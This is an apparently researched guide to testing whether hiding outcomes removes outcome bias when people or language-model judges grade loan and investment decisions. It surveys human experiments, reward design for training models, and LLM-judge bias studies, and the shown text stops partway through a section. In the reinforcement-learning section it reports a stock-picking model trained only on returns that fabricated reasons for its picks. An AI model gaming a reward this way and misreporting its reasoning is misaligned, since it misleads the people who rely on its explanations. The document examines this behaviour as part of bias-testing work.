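# How to test whether outcome blinding works when people or language models label investment and credit decisions

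## Why hiding the result may not remove its influence on a rating

Outcome blinding means hiding how a decision turned out from whoever grades it. Luck plays a large part in lending and investing, so careful lenders sometimes lose money and careless ones sometimes get it back. The graders may be people, such as credit reviewers, or language models prompted to act as graders. Their grades may be used in staff appraisals or to train other models. A tester can check whether blinding works by giving graders the same decision with a good result and with a bad one, then comparing the grades.

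Suppose a bank lends a bakery $50,000 for a year at 9 percent interest. The loan officer has three years of accounts, a clean repayment record and bank statistics showing a 4 percent chance of default for such borrowers. The bank would lose $30,000 of the principal in a default, and it pays $2,000 to raise the money either way. The expected profit is 0.96 × $4,500 − 0.04 × $30,000 − $2,000, or $1,120, so the officer approves the loan. Seven months later a burst water main closes the street, the bakery shuts and the bank loses the $30,000. A reviewer then has to label the approval as sound or unsound.

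The approval was sound given the information the officer had, and the default does not change that information. Trust law applies the same standard to investments. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a section of the state's trust code, a trustee's compliance depends on the trustee's conduct and the circumstances at the time of the decision, not on the return. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Reviewing compliance* also bars hindsight but has no clause about returns.

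### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) divides the information around a decision into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knows at the time of the decision. In the bakery case, it might be the officer's impression from visiting the shop. Judge information is what only the person evaluating the decision later knows, such as the default. Joint information is what both know, such as the accounts and the 4 percent figure.

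Outcome bias is a change in the rating of a decision caused by its result, when the rater already has all the relevant information the decision maker had. In Baron and Hershey's terms, no "actor information" (relevant facts known only to the decision maker) remains, and the result is the only thing the rater knows that the decision maker did not. If the rating still changes with the result, the rater is responding to something the decision maker could not have known or used to decide better.

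Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once a result is known, how probable or foreseeable it was. This error about a probability can cause outcome bias, which is an error about a grade. A reviewer who hears of the default and now puts the bakery's original risk at 15 percent shows hindsight bias. At 15 percent the loan has an expected loss of $2,675, so the reviewer will probably mark the approval down as well. Another reviewer may accept that the original risk was 4 percent and still mark the approval down because of the default. Baron and Hershey tested for this direct effect by telling their subjects the probabilities, and they found it.

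The two biases do not always change together. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of people who investigate patient-safety incidents, participants held staff more responsible when outcomes were worse but did not rate the incidents as more avoidable. However, the avoidability ratings averaged about 4 out of 5 at every level of severity, which weakens the evidence that the biases are separate. *Investigators are human too* suggests that hindsight bias may have raised all of these ratings.

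*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) tested three ways to reduce the influence of a known result: having participants estimate the risk before learning the result, having them imagine other results, and giving them an expert's figure for the original probability. The expert's figure worked best. But a stated probability acts on hindsight bias, and a grader who believes the figure can still rate the loan lower because it defaulted.

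### When the result is legitimate evidence

A result can be good evidence about a decision when the rater does not know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey acknowledged that, without other information, it is reasonable to suspect that a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision. In law, Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* (2016) ties the strength of such evidence to how much more likely the result is under one account of the facts than under the other.

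Suppose the reviewer of the bakery loan cannot tell whether the officer read the accounts. Suppose also that one in ten of the bank's approvals is careless, and that carelessly approved loans default 12 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for carefully approved ones. A default then triples the odds that the approval was careless, from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent. Repayment would have lowered it only to about 9 percent. Even after a default, the approval was more likely careful than careless. If the file documents the officer's checks, the default adds no information about them.

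Courts disagree about when jurors should learn facts that the decision-maker didn't know. Wittlin discusses *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. The majority kept the jury from learning that the driver was unarmed because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Their argument works only because the facts at the time of the decision were in dispute.

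A series of results can also reveal a probability that nobody knew. In Baron and Hershey's example, each draw from a deck with an unknown share of red cards provides evidence about that share, whereas draws with replacement from an ordinary deck provide none because that share is already known. If the bank makes 500 loans like the bakery's and 45 default instead of the expected 20, its estimated default rate of 4 percent is almost certainly wrong, at least if the defaults were independent, which they would not be in a recession. The bank should then change its estimate for the next loan, but the earlier approvals remain sound unless the officers could have found the error at the time.

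Hedden (2019) argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that it is often rational to raise one's estimate of how likely an outcome was after learning that it happened. One reason is that raters in experiments rarely have all the evidence the decision maker had. A railroad employee knows things about a stretch of track that a briefing document doesn't convey, and a derailment is some evidence of what those things were. Hedden also argues that a rater with all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. For example, someone who has forgotten one step of a regression might calculate an exposed person's cancer risk as either 0.999 or 0.001, depending on that step. Learning that the person did get cancer is a good reason to favor 0.999. Hedden concludes that efforts to blind jurors to outcomes may be a step in the wrong direction.

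Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that empirical researchers often recognize these principles already. This is true of Baron and Hershey, who told subjects that they had all the relevant information and stated the odds. Hedden's argument is a much stronger objection to ratings of real credit files, which are incomplete and seldom include a correct probability. In those ratings, a gap between good and bad results combines a justified update with a bias, and the gap alone does not show how much each contributes. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron later criticized research on judgment by outcomes on similar grounds. Lipshitz answered that one can study the practice without settling whether it is a bias. Anyone testing a blinding protocol does have to settle that question, and can do so by giving raters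 complete files. Hedden's argument also implies a drawback of blinding, because when a file contains little information, hiding the default also hides whatever raters could have learned from it.

### Holding people to results

There is a separate case for making people answer for results, and it does not depend on what the results prove. The economist Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works and can pay only according to the result *x*. The best contract *s*(*x*) satisfies

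1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)],

where *u* is the employee's utility from pay, *f*<sub>L</sub> and *f*<sub>H</sub> give the likelihood of the result under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. When a result is likelier under low effort than under high, the bracket is negative and pay drops. Yet the employer in this model already knows that the employee worked hard, because the contract made hard work worthwhile. The pay cut is there to keep the incentive alive, and it carries no verdict on the employee's conduct.

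Holmström (1979) explained that the incentive problem arises because an employer cannot observe an employee's actions, and that the natural remedy is to monitor them. His later lecture sets out the informativeness principle, which holds that an extra signal is worth including in a contract only if it provides more information about what the employee did. If a case file already shows all of the loan officer's work, the loan's default adds no information about that work, so there is no reason to include it even in an incentive scheme.

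Holding people accountable for results may also discipline them over time. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament, and found long-term benefits from holding them accountable for outcomes. Baron and Hershey grant that it can make sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse, because it is usually hard to know what the actor knew and a clear rule sets a precedent.

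These arguments concern pay, blame and punishment, and don't justify rating the officer's reasoning lower. People make roughly the same distinction. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, consequences affect how much people blame someone but hardly affect how wrong they think the act was. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, the effect of outcomes on blame fell by half when participants saw the contrasting cases together, but outcomes affected punishment either way.

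Kneer and Skoczeń studied how an outcome affects blame and punishment with a story about a farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. The flood raised blame mainly by making the danger seem more foreseeable and the farmer more negligent. Those judgments explained only about a third of the flood's effect on punishment. A label meant to capture decision quality should therefore come from a question about the reasoning, because a question about blame or deserved penalties can lead raters to count the result.

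### What a biased label teaches a model

Developers now use ratings of financial decisions to help train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned more. The reward can come directly from the market or from a judge. In *Fin-PRM* (2025), the judge is a large language model that scores each step of a financial argument from 0 to 1 on its logic, correctness and progress toward the answer.

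In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pick Chinese stocks from daily news, rewarding it only for the ten-day return above the market index. Its cumulative return over a four-month test was 37.6 percent, against 32.6 percent for the untrained model. But its score for consistency between evidence, reasoning and decision fell from 0.897 to 0.437, and its hallucination rate rose from 0.019 to 0.225. The model had learned which stocks went up and made up reasons for buying them. On US stocks it earned less than the untrained model. The test was short, the market was rising, and another language model supplied the consistency scores, but the drop in those scores is very large.

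Training on outcomes is sometimes appropriate. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on realized returns outperformed every frontier model in the comparison. The task was to forecast returns, so realized returns were the right thing to score against. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), whose cases include loan applications, uses outcomes to help build and audit the cases, but never as the probabilities the model should learn.

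To correct for luck, Sun and colleagues added a judge's score *s*, between 0 and 1, for the quality of the reasoning. In one version, the reward for a return *r* is *r*(0.5 + *s*) after a gain and *r*(2 − *s*) after a loss. Reasoning that deserves a score of 0.8 therefore gets a reward of 13 after a gain of 10 and −12 after a loss of 10. Their judge scores the evidence, the reasoning and the decision, and the return enters the formula separately. Suppose instead that the judge knew the return and gave the same reasoning 0.9 after the gain and 0.5 after the loss. The rewards would become 14 and −15, so the score would amplify the effect of luck instead of reducing it.

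The damage also doesn't average out over many cases. If graders give a sound approval 8 points when the borrower repays and 5 when the borrower defaults, the average grade is 8 − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of default. Loans like the bakery's average 7.88. Equally sound loans with a 20 percent chance of default, at an interest rate that covers the risk, average 7.4. A model trained on those grades learns to turn down riskier loans even when the interest makes the risk worth taking. In investing, the same graders would favor positions that usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot.

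### How a result survives blinding

Telling graders to ignore the result is easy but may not be enough. Most of Baron and Hershey's subjects agreed, when asked, that the result should not count, but it affected their ratings anyway. A blinding protocol goes further by removing the outcome, and traces of it, from a case file before anyone rates the decision. For the bakery, that means taking out at least the default notice and the record of the loss.

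Other details in the file can still reveal a hidden result. The correspondence may include someone from collections, or the last entry may be dated five months before the loan was due. Summaries written after a default are a particular problem because their author may have emphasized the risk that led to it. For example, a summary of a loan to a bakery may dwell on its dependence on a single street without mentioning that the street closed.

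The rater may also know the result from elsewhere. A local reviewer may have seen that the borrower's shop has closed, and an analyst who reads an anonymized file on a famous bankruptcy will often recognize the company. If the bank sends only defaulted loans for review, reviewers can infer the default from receiving the file, however thoroughly it has been edited.

When a language model is the judge, its training data may contain the outcome. A model trained on years of financial news may match revenue figures to a company and to what later happened to it. Sun and colleagues limited their test period based on their model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, and acknowledged that this kept them from testing across full market cycles.

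All of these are forms of leakage, meaning any way a blinded rater can learn or infer more about the actual outcome than the information available at the time of the decision predicts. A correct guess alone doesn't show leakage. A rater who reads the bakery's blinded file and guesses that it repaid will be right for about 96 in 100 such loans without any leakage.

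## What experiments on people have found

Experiments on outcome bias usually use outcome pairs, which are two versions of one case that differ only in whether the decision turned out well or badly. The outcome effect is the mean rating of the good-outcome versions minus the mean rating of the bad-outcome versions. It should be close to zero if raters judge only the decision, but in the experiments below it is nearly always well above zero. Most raters were students or paid online participants, and they judged surgery, gambles and simple investments. Very little of this research concerns credit.

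### Surgery

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 undergraduates each read 15 short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

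The outcome effect averaged 0.70 points across the seven outcome pairs. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3 percent of the 140 comparisons, rated the failed version higher in 9.3 percent and gave both the same rating in the rest. The ties probably hide some bias, because each student saw both versions of every case and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it.

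A student might suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something not mentioned in the case description. That suspicion is less reasonable when the patient makes the decision, since a patient has no special medical knowledge. In those cases the outcome effect was smaller, at 0.48 points, but still clearly above zero.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven rated decisions higher when they had succeeded. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the result, but they rated successful decisions higher by 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points. A reviewer's statement that a default did not affect their rating is therefore weak evidence that it did not.

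Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. When the physician made the decision, ratings averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made it, they averaged 1.76 and 0.90. The gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations of the individual ratings (Cohen's *d*), both large by the usual standards of psychology.

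Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether the result should count. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, their participants tended to agree that it should, with average agreement above 4 on a 5-point scale in all four groups. Only 44 people said it probably or definitely should not. Those 44 still rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96 (*d* = 0.64), but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

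Participants gave their rating before they were asked whether results should count, so some may have been defending an answer they had already given. But many may think that a good decision is one that turns out well. If so, part of the large effect comes from how they understood the question, and a labeling form that asks for "decision quality" without defining it would have the same problem. Yet when participants explained their ratings in writing, only about one in six mentioned the result.

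In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey looked for a reason why results have this influence. Forty-one students rated similar cases on a wider scale, from −30 to 30, and the outcome effect was 4.97 points for surgery that a physician chose and 4.15 for surgery that a patient chose. The students also rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision, such as the chance that the operation would leave the patient better off than ten more years of pain would. Each argument was as good before the operation as after it, but for the physicians' decisions, students gave more weight to the favorable arguments after a success and to the unfavorable ones after a failure.

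This did not happen for the patients' decisions, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why. A shift in attention is therefore at most part of the cause. Such a shift could also slant the summaries people write after a default.

### Gambles and investments

Medical stories always leave something out, so a rater may doubt that 8 percent was the right figure for this patient. Baron and Hershey therefore ran a third experiment with 40 students and simple gambles. They told the students to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew no more than the students did.

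In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across the four gambles, the outcome effect was 9.91 points, about twice as large as for surgery. Students rated the decision higher after the better result in 60.0 percent of comparisons and lower in 11.9 percent. The bias remained even when the probabilities were perfectly clear.

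The students also reacted to what the rejected option would have produced. When the man took the safe $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The average effect of these forgone results was 5.03 points. The equivalent in lending is a rejected applicant who borrows from another bank and repays. A blinding protocol that removes defaults from the records of approved loans but leaves such repayments in the records of rejected applications will not prevent this bias.

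The fifth experiment set the result against the quality of the decision. Its subjects were 111 students in a course on thinking and decision making that Baron taught. Each imagined another student who twice chose a deck of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card paid each of them $20, and a black card paid nothing. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, a "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. The other student always switched decks after the first draw and either won both times or lost both times.

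When the mystery deck came first, the first card gave information about the second choice. Someone who starts out thinking every mix is equally likely should put the chance that the next card is red at 2/3 after drawing a red card and 1/3 after drawing a black one. With the ordinary deck, the chance is always 1/2. So it makes sense to stay with the mystery deck after a win and leave it after a loss. The other student left it in both cases, so the decision was better after a loss than after a win.

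Before and after learning what happened, the subjects said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to let this student make two further choices for them. The table shows how many changed their minds.

| First deck and result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
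| Ordinary deck, lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

About 60 percent of the subjects didn't change their judgments, but those who did mostly favored the person who won money, even when the person who lost had chosen better. Only a few subjects mentioned that people could learn something from the mystery deck. So the experiment shows that a result can outweigh a subtle point about decision quality that most people overlook, but not that it would outweigh an obvious mistake.

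None of these experiments shows whether good results raise ratings or bad results lower them, because that requires a no-outcome baseline, a version of the case written without any result. A laboratory experiment in Tilburg came close to having one, and it used real money. In each of 67 pairs of students, one played an investor and the other a client. The investor divided the client's 100 points between a safe asset that earned nothing and a risky one that gained 250 percent with probability 1/3 and otherwise lost everything. The expected return on the risky asset was 1/3 × 250 − 2/3 × 100, or about 16.7 percent. The client saw how the investor had divided the points and then paid a reward of 0 to 100 points out of separate money.

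Thirty-three of the clients learned the result before choosing the reward. On average, they gave 28.78 points when the risky asset had gained and 10.54 when it had lost. The other 34 chose the reward before learning the result and gave averages of 18.72 and 18.94, respectively. The outcome effect was thus 18.24 points when clients knew the result and practically zero when they did not. Compared with rewards chosen without knowing the result, knowing about a gain raised the reward by about 10 points and knowing about a loss lowered it by about 8.

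Each pair stayed together for five rounds, so clients had a good reason to reward investment choices they liked and to ignore luck. Clients who saw the result still rewarded luck. Those who chose the reward before seeing the result show what perfect blinding would achieve. Blinding was easier in their case because nobody had to edit the result out of a file, which could have left traces.

In a follow-up, 297 Americans imagined an adviser who put either $1,500 or $8,500 of their $10,000 into the same risky asset. Those who learned the result rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the result separately, so they could complain about a loss without blaming the adviser. Even so, compared with no information about the result, gains raised ratings of the decision a lot and losses lowered them modestly. For the $1,500 investment, the effect of a loss was not statistically significant.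 A tester who compared only bad outcomes with a no-outcome baseline could therefore miss most of the bias.

A third experiment, in Heidelberg, gave clients an obvious standard for judging the decision. Each of 162 clients first picked one of five investment strategies, from very conservative to aggressive growth, and then saw what the adviser had done and how it had turned out. Clients could express four levels of satisfaction with the decision, on a scale where zero is neutral. They were more satisfied on average with advisers who had gone against their wishes and made a gain (1.1) than with advisers who had followed their wishes and made a loss (0.6). The decision still affected their satisfaction, because after a loss they were clearly more satisfied with advisers who had done as they asked.

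### Hiding luck and seeing effort

When luck affects a grade, the grade may depend less on what it is supposed to measure. Brownback and Kuhn (2019) tested this with a die roll in *Understanding Outcome Bias*. One player, the principal, started with $7 and one winning number, and won $6 if that number came up. Another player, the agent, started with $13 and could buy the principal up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The principal always saw how many the agent had bought, and could then reduce the agent's earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar deducted.

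The 33 principals who saw the roll before deciding punished winning agents $0.67 less than losing agents who had made the same effort. They reduced the punishment by $0.36 for each extra number an agent bought. A lucky roll helped an agent about as much as buying 1.9 more numbers, which Brownback and Kuhn report as 1.4 standard deviations of effort. Another 33 principals, who decided before they saw the roll, reduced the punishment by $0.57 for each extra number.

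In their introduction, Brownback and Kuhn describe punishment as twice as responsive to effort when principals couldn't see the roll. The actual increase, from $0.36 to $0.57, is 58 percent and only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08). If the increase is real, blinding would help grades distinguish careful from careless work, as well as removing bias.

In another version of the game, the principals could choose whether to see the roll before deciding on the punishment. About 90 percent looked when it was free, and 30 percent looked even when it cost them 25 cents. If a bank makes blinding optional, most of its reviewers will probably look up the result.

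The agents seemed to understand the bias better. When they controlled what the principal saw, they revealed 85 percent of wins and 46 percent of losses, and 64 percent of them were willing to pay to reveal a win. Revealing a win reduced the punishment by $0.44 compared with hiding it. Principals also seemed to treat a hidden roll as a sign of a loss. Loan officers who help prepare their own case files have the same reason to reveal good outcomes, and once some of them do, a file that doesn't reveal the outcome starts to look like a default.

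Brownback and Kuhn then tested whether neutral judges would do better. They recruited people online who had no stake in the roll, gave each of them $3.50 and let them pay 10 cents for every dollar they took from an agent. The 99 judges who saw the roll took $0.28 less after a win and $0.20 less for each extra number the agent had bought. Brownback and Kuhn again put the effect of luck at 1.4 standard deviations of effort and call the bias as large as the principals'. Measured in numbers bought, it is somewhat smaller, at 1.4 instead of 1.9. By either measure, the judges were biased even without a stake in the roll, so an independent reviewer who knows the result is not a substitute for a blinded one.

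Another 100 people judged the agents without punishing anyone. They saw an agent's effort and the roll in a single round, then guessed how many numbers that agent had bought on average over all 13 rounds. They earned $1 if their guess was within 0.1 of the truth. A win raised the average guess by 0.16 numbers, even though the die roll gives no information about an agent's habits. This effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation of effort, is much smaller than the one on punishment. But it shows that results can distort what people believe about decision makers, as well as how harshly they treat them.

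### When clients cannot see the decision

A result can be fair evidence when the rater does not know what the decision maker did. Another set of experiments tested whether people use results sensibly in that situation. Students playing advisers learned whether their client preferred low or high risk before choosing between a low-risk and a high-risk lottery with the same average payoff. The client then rated the adviser from 1 to 7.

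In the first experiment, clients saw both the adviser's choice and its result, and their ratings did not affect the adviser's pay. The average rating was 5.17 when the adviser had chosen the kind of lottery the client preferred and 4.02 when the adviser had not. The result had a larger effect, with averages of 5.63 after above-average payoffs and 3.91 after below-average ones. In the second experiment, the ratings determined the advisers' pay, and the adviser's choice had little effect on the ratings. They averaged 4.72 when advisers had respected the client's preference and 4.34 when they had not, compared with 5.47 after good results and 3.69 after bad ones.

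Some clients also saw a ranking of how other clients' lotteries had turned out. The ranking contained no information about their own adviser's choice, but in the second experiment it widened the gap between ratings after good and bad results from 1.78 to 2.64 points. Advisers whose clients saw the ranking respected their clients' preferences in 56.5 percent of choices, compared with 76.1 percent for other advisers. A portfolio benchmark in a loan file could have a similar effect on reviewers, even if the file never mentions how the loan itself performed.

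The third experiment hid the adviser's choice, so clients had to infer it from the payoff. The risky lottery was more likely to produce very high or very low payoffs, and the safe one was more likely to produce payoffs near the middle. A client who wanted high risk should therefore have taken a very low payoff as a sign that the adviser had done as asked, and a client who wanted low risk should have been suspicious of a very high one. Both kinds of client instead gave higher ratings to higher payoffs, in almost identical patterns. They rewarded the payoff and ignored what it implied about the adviser's choice, rather than overreacting to good evidence. An early version of this research, *Subjective Evaluations of Risk Taking Decisions Determinants and Consequences of Outcome Bias*, also found evaluations biased toward results in all of its experiments.

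### Were raters sharing their gains?

In several of these experiments, the person who rated the decision also received its payoff. A client who has just won may reward the investor out of generosity, or because keeping everything seems unfair. In Brownback and Kuhn's game, a principal who loses has $7 while the agent has between $11 and $13, so some principals may punish the agent to even things out. People can act on any of these motives without misjudging the decision.

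Simple generosity doesn't explain the Tilburg data well. A client who shares according to wealth should pay less after a large loss than after a small one. But when the risky asset lost, the size of the investment made no detectable difference to the reward. When the asset gained, each additional point invested raised the reward by 0.46 points. The bias also appeared in the follow-up with imaginary advisers, where there was no money to share.

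Brownback and Kuhn point out that their neutral judges were always poorer than both players, and that paying to punish made them poorer still. This doesn't completely rule out a concern for fairness, because a judge might want to reduce the gap between the two players. The guesses about agents' habits are better evidence, because someone who wants to even out incomes has no reason to guess that an unlucky agent bought fewer numbers in other rounds, especially when a wrong guess forfeits a dollar.

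Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, used an experiment designed to separate outcome bias from a wish to share winnings. An agent chose one of two lotteries for a principal, who saw the choice and what both lotteries paid. The principal then gave a fixed bonus either to that agent or to another participant picked at random, so the bonus cost the principal nothing. The lottery payouts depended on which of three equally likely states occurred, as in this example.

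| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Worse lottery, first arrangement | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Worse lottery, second arrangement | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The better lottery offers equal chances of 11, 6 and 1, while the worse one offers equal chances of 10, 5 and 0. Anyone who prefers more money should want the better lottery, whatever their attitude to risk. The worse lottery pays more in two of the three states in the first arrangement, but in only one in the second. The better lottery pays the same amounts in both arrangements, so a principal who only wants to share winnings should treat an agent who chose it the same way in both.

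In the first arrangement, 71 percent of the principals whose bonuses favored one choice over the other were more likely to give the bonus to an agent who had picked the worse lottery. Yet these principals picked the better lottery when choosing for themselves. The pattern was absent in the second arrangement and among principals who had to decide on the bonus before they knew the state.

Loewenfeld estimates that principals on average put 59 percent of the weight on which lottery had paid more and 41 percent on which one was better in advance, but few individuals were near that average. Roughly two thirds seem to have gone entirely by the result, and most of the others ignored it. Principals tended to be more biased if they answered faster or scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. A bank that finds a moderate outcome effect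 in its review team may therefore have a few very biased reviewers and several unbiased ones, so it should look at each reviewer's ratings before deciding what to fix.

The agents expected this bias and, if anything, overestimated it. In the first arrangement, most agents whose principals would see the result believed that the worse lottery gave them a better chance of the bonus. But a majority still chose the better lottery. Economics students and agents who scored high on cognitive reflection were more likely to act on their beliefs and choose the worse lottery. Biased grades may do the most damage among people, or models, that are good at working out what earns a reward.

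### Were raters following the experimenter's cues?

Someone who reads two cases that differ only in their ending may conclude that the experimenter wants the ending to count. People also use "bad decision" to mean a decision that turned out badly, and participants may have understood the question that way. Either would produce an outcome effect even if participants made no error in judging the decision.

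Baron and Hershey designed their fourth experiment partly to address this. They told 29 students that the physician never performed the operation and had no relevant information beyond what the students could read. They also asked the students to predict the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor. That question is hard to mistake for one about how a past operation went. They then excluded the answers of students who thought the result should count. The outcome effect was 2.90 points for the decision, on the scale from −30 to 30, and 3.41 for competence. Both effects were statistically significant but considerably smaller than most of the earlier ones, so clear instructions may have helped.

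In the card experiment, each student saw only one ending, so they could not make the comparison that might have revealed the experiment's purpose. They also stated how much money they would give up or demand, and did not have to say what makes a decision good. Aiyer and colleagues also showed each person only one ending and found larger effects than the original ones, but differences between the designs make the effects difficult to compare directly.

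Showing participants only one ending doesn't remove every cue. Before giving a rating, Aiyer and colleagues' participants had to answer four questions about the case correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded. This ensured that everyone knew the result, but may also have suggested that it was important. The Tilburg follow-up argued that people weren't simply using whatever information the experimenter gave them, because good and bad news would then have moved ratings by similar amounts, and good news moved them more. This argument is not very convincing, because people could follow a cue more eagerly when the news is good.

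Cues about what the experimenter wants and loose wording may well explain part of the effects in written cases, but they can't easily explain the results of games played for real money. Brownback and Kuhn's players had to pass a comprehension quiz, and their principals lost money whenever they punished someone. The participants who guessed agents' habits could earn more by ignoring the die. It is hard to see why people would repeatedly pay, or risk a dollar, just to please an experimenter.

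It is less clear whether people would stand by their biased ratings if they saw the consequences. Loewenfeld's *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (2025) describes the design of a larger online experiment to test this. Principals would see a summary of their bonus decisions and the incentives these created, and could then revise some of them. Principals who were biased by mistake should correct their decisions, while those who believe in rewarding results should leave them alone or reward results even more. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (2025), lists a target of 880 participants and marks the trial as completed in March 2025. It included no results when Loewenfeld last updated it in February 2026.

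### Professionals and credit decisions

None of these experiments used loan officers as raters or credit files as cases. Accounting researchers have studied outcome effects in capital budgeting and auditing, which are closer to lending than surgery is, but there is little research on credit decisions. The investment experiments are the nearest substitute, but their raters knew the exact odds and could grasp the whole decision quickly. A credit reviewer has to work out the odds from accounts, collateral and repayment history, often without being sure that the file is complete.

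Outcome bias could be larger or smaller in credit reviews than in these experiments. A reviewer who has to estimate the risk can also show hindsight bias, which the experiments with stated odds largely prevented. But a long file gives the reviewer more information than a short story does, and a trained reviewer may know better than a student what a sound approval looks like. Aiyer and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias. Experience and high stakes evidently don't eliminate it, though. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a study in which professional basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one.

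A bank therefore can't use this literature to estimate how large an outcome effect to expect. An effect of 1.10 standard deviations in online ratings of a bypass operation is a poor guide to how much knowing about a default will change an experienced reviewer's judgment of a small-business loan. The bank has to measure the effect with its own reviewers and its own kind of file.

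## What is known about language-model judges that see irrelevant information

Very few studies have directly tested whether a language model grades the same decision differently depending on whether the result was good or bad. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for an investment or credit decision. The most direct test is from 2023, used models that are now obsolete, and measured judgments of negligence and blame instead of decision quality. Newer studies test related questions, such as whether knowing the result changes a model's probability estimates, or whether an irrelevant label changes its verdicts. These studies give a bank good reason to test its language-model judge, but they don't provide an estimate of how much knowing the outcome will change the judge's grades.

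### The same conduct with and without harm

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 Chat 70b and Gemini Pro. In the scenarios, someone takes a risk that either causes harm or doesn't. In one experiment, each model estimated the danger before learning the outcome. After learning it, the model rated how probable the harm had been, how much reason the person had to expect it, how reckless and negligent the person was, and how much blame and punishment they deserved.

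For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the result changed all six ratings by 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.83 among people. Part of this difference is because the models' answers varied less than people's, which makes any gap look larger in standard deviations. For Gemini Pro, only the two ratings about probability changed significantly, but just 28 of its 100 responses were usable. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had given similar estimates of the danger in both groups before the result was revealed, so giving an estimate first did not prevent the result from changing their later ratings.

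In the other experiment, the models saw both versions together. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the versions, although it still assigned much more blame and punishment when harm occurred. Claude 2.1's effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73 standard deviations, while its effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2, most effects grew. A tester who puts both versions of a loan file in one prompt could therefore miss much of the bias a judge shows when it grades one file at a time, as it would in normal use.

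None of the six questions is about whether the decision was good given the information available, although the ones on recklessness and negligence are close to that. The experiments compared a bad result only with a neutral one, so they did not measure how a large gain would affect a rating.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of eight judges, found that stronger judges are less biased but still show some bias. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32 percent of the verdicts of the small model Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7 and 14.7 percent of those of the stronger MiniMax models. Current judges may therefore show smaller effects than those measured in 2023, but it would be rash to assume that the effects have disappeared.

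### Newer tests of hindsight and luck

Jhang (2026) tested current models for hindsight bias in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. A model estimated the probability of a consequence from the situation alone. In separate calls, it was told that the consequence had occurred and asked what it would have predicted, with or without an instruction to ignore the outcome.

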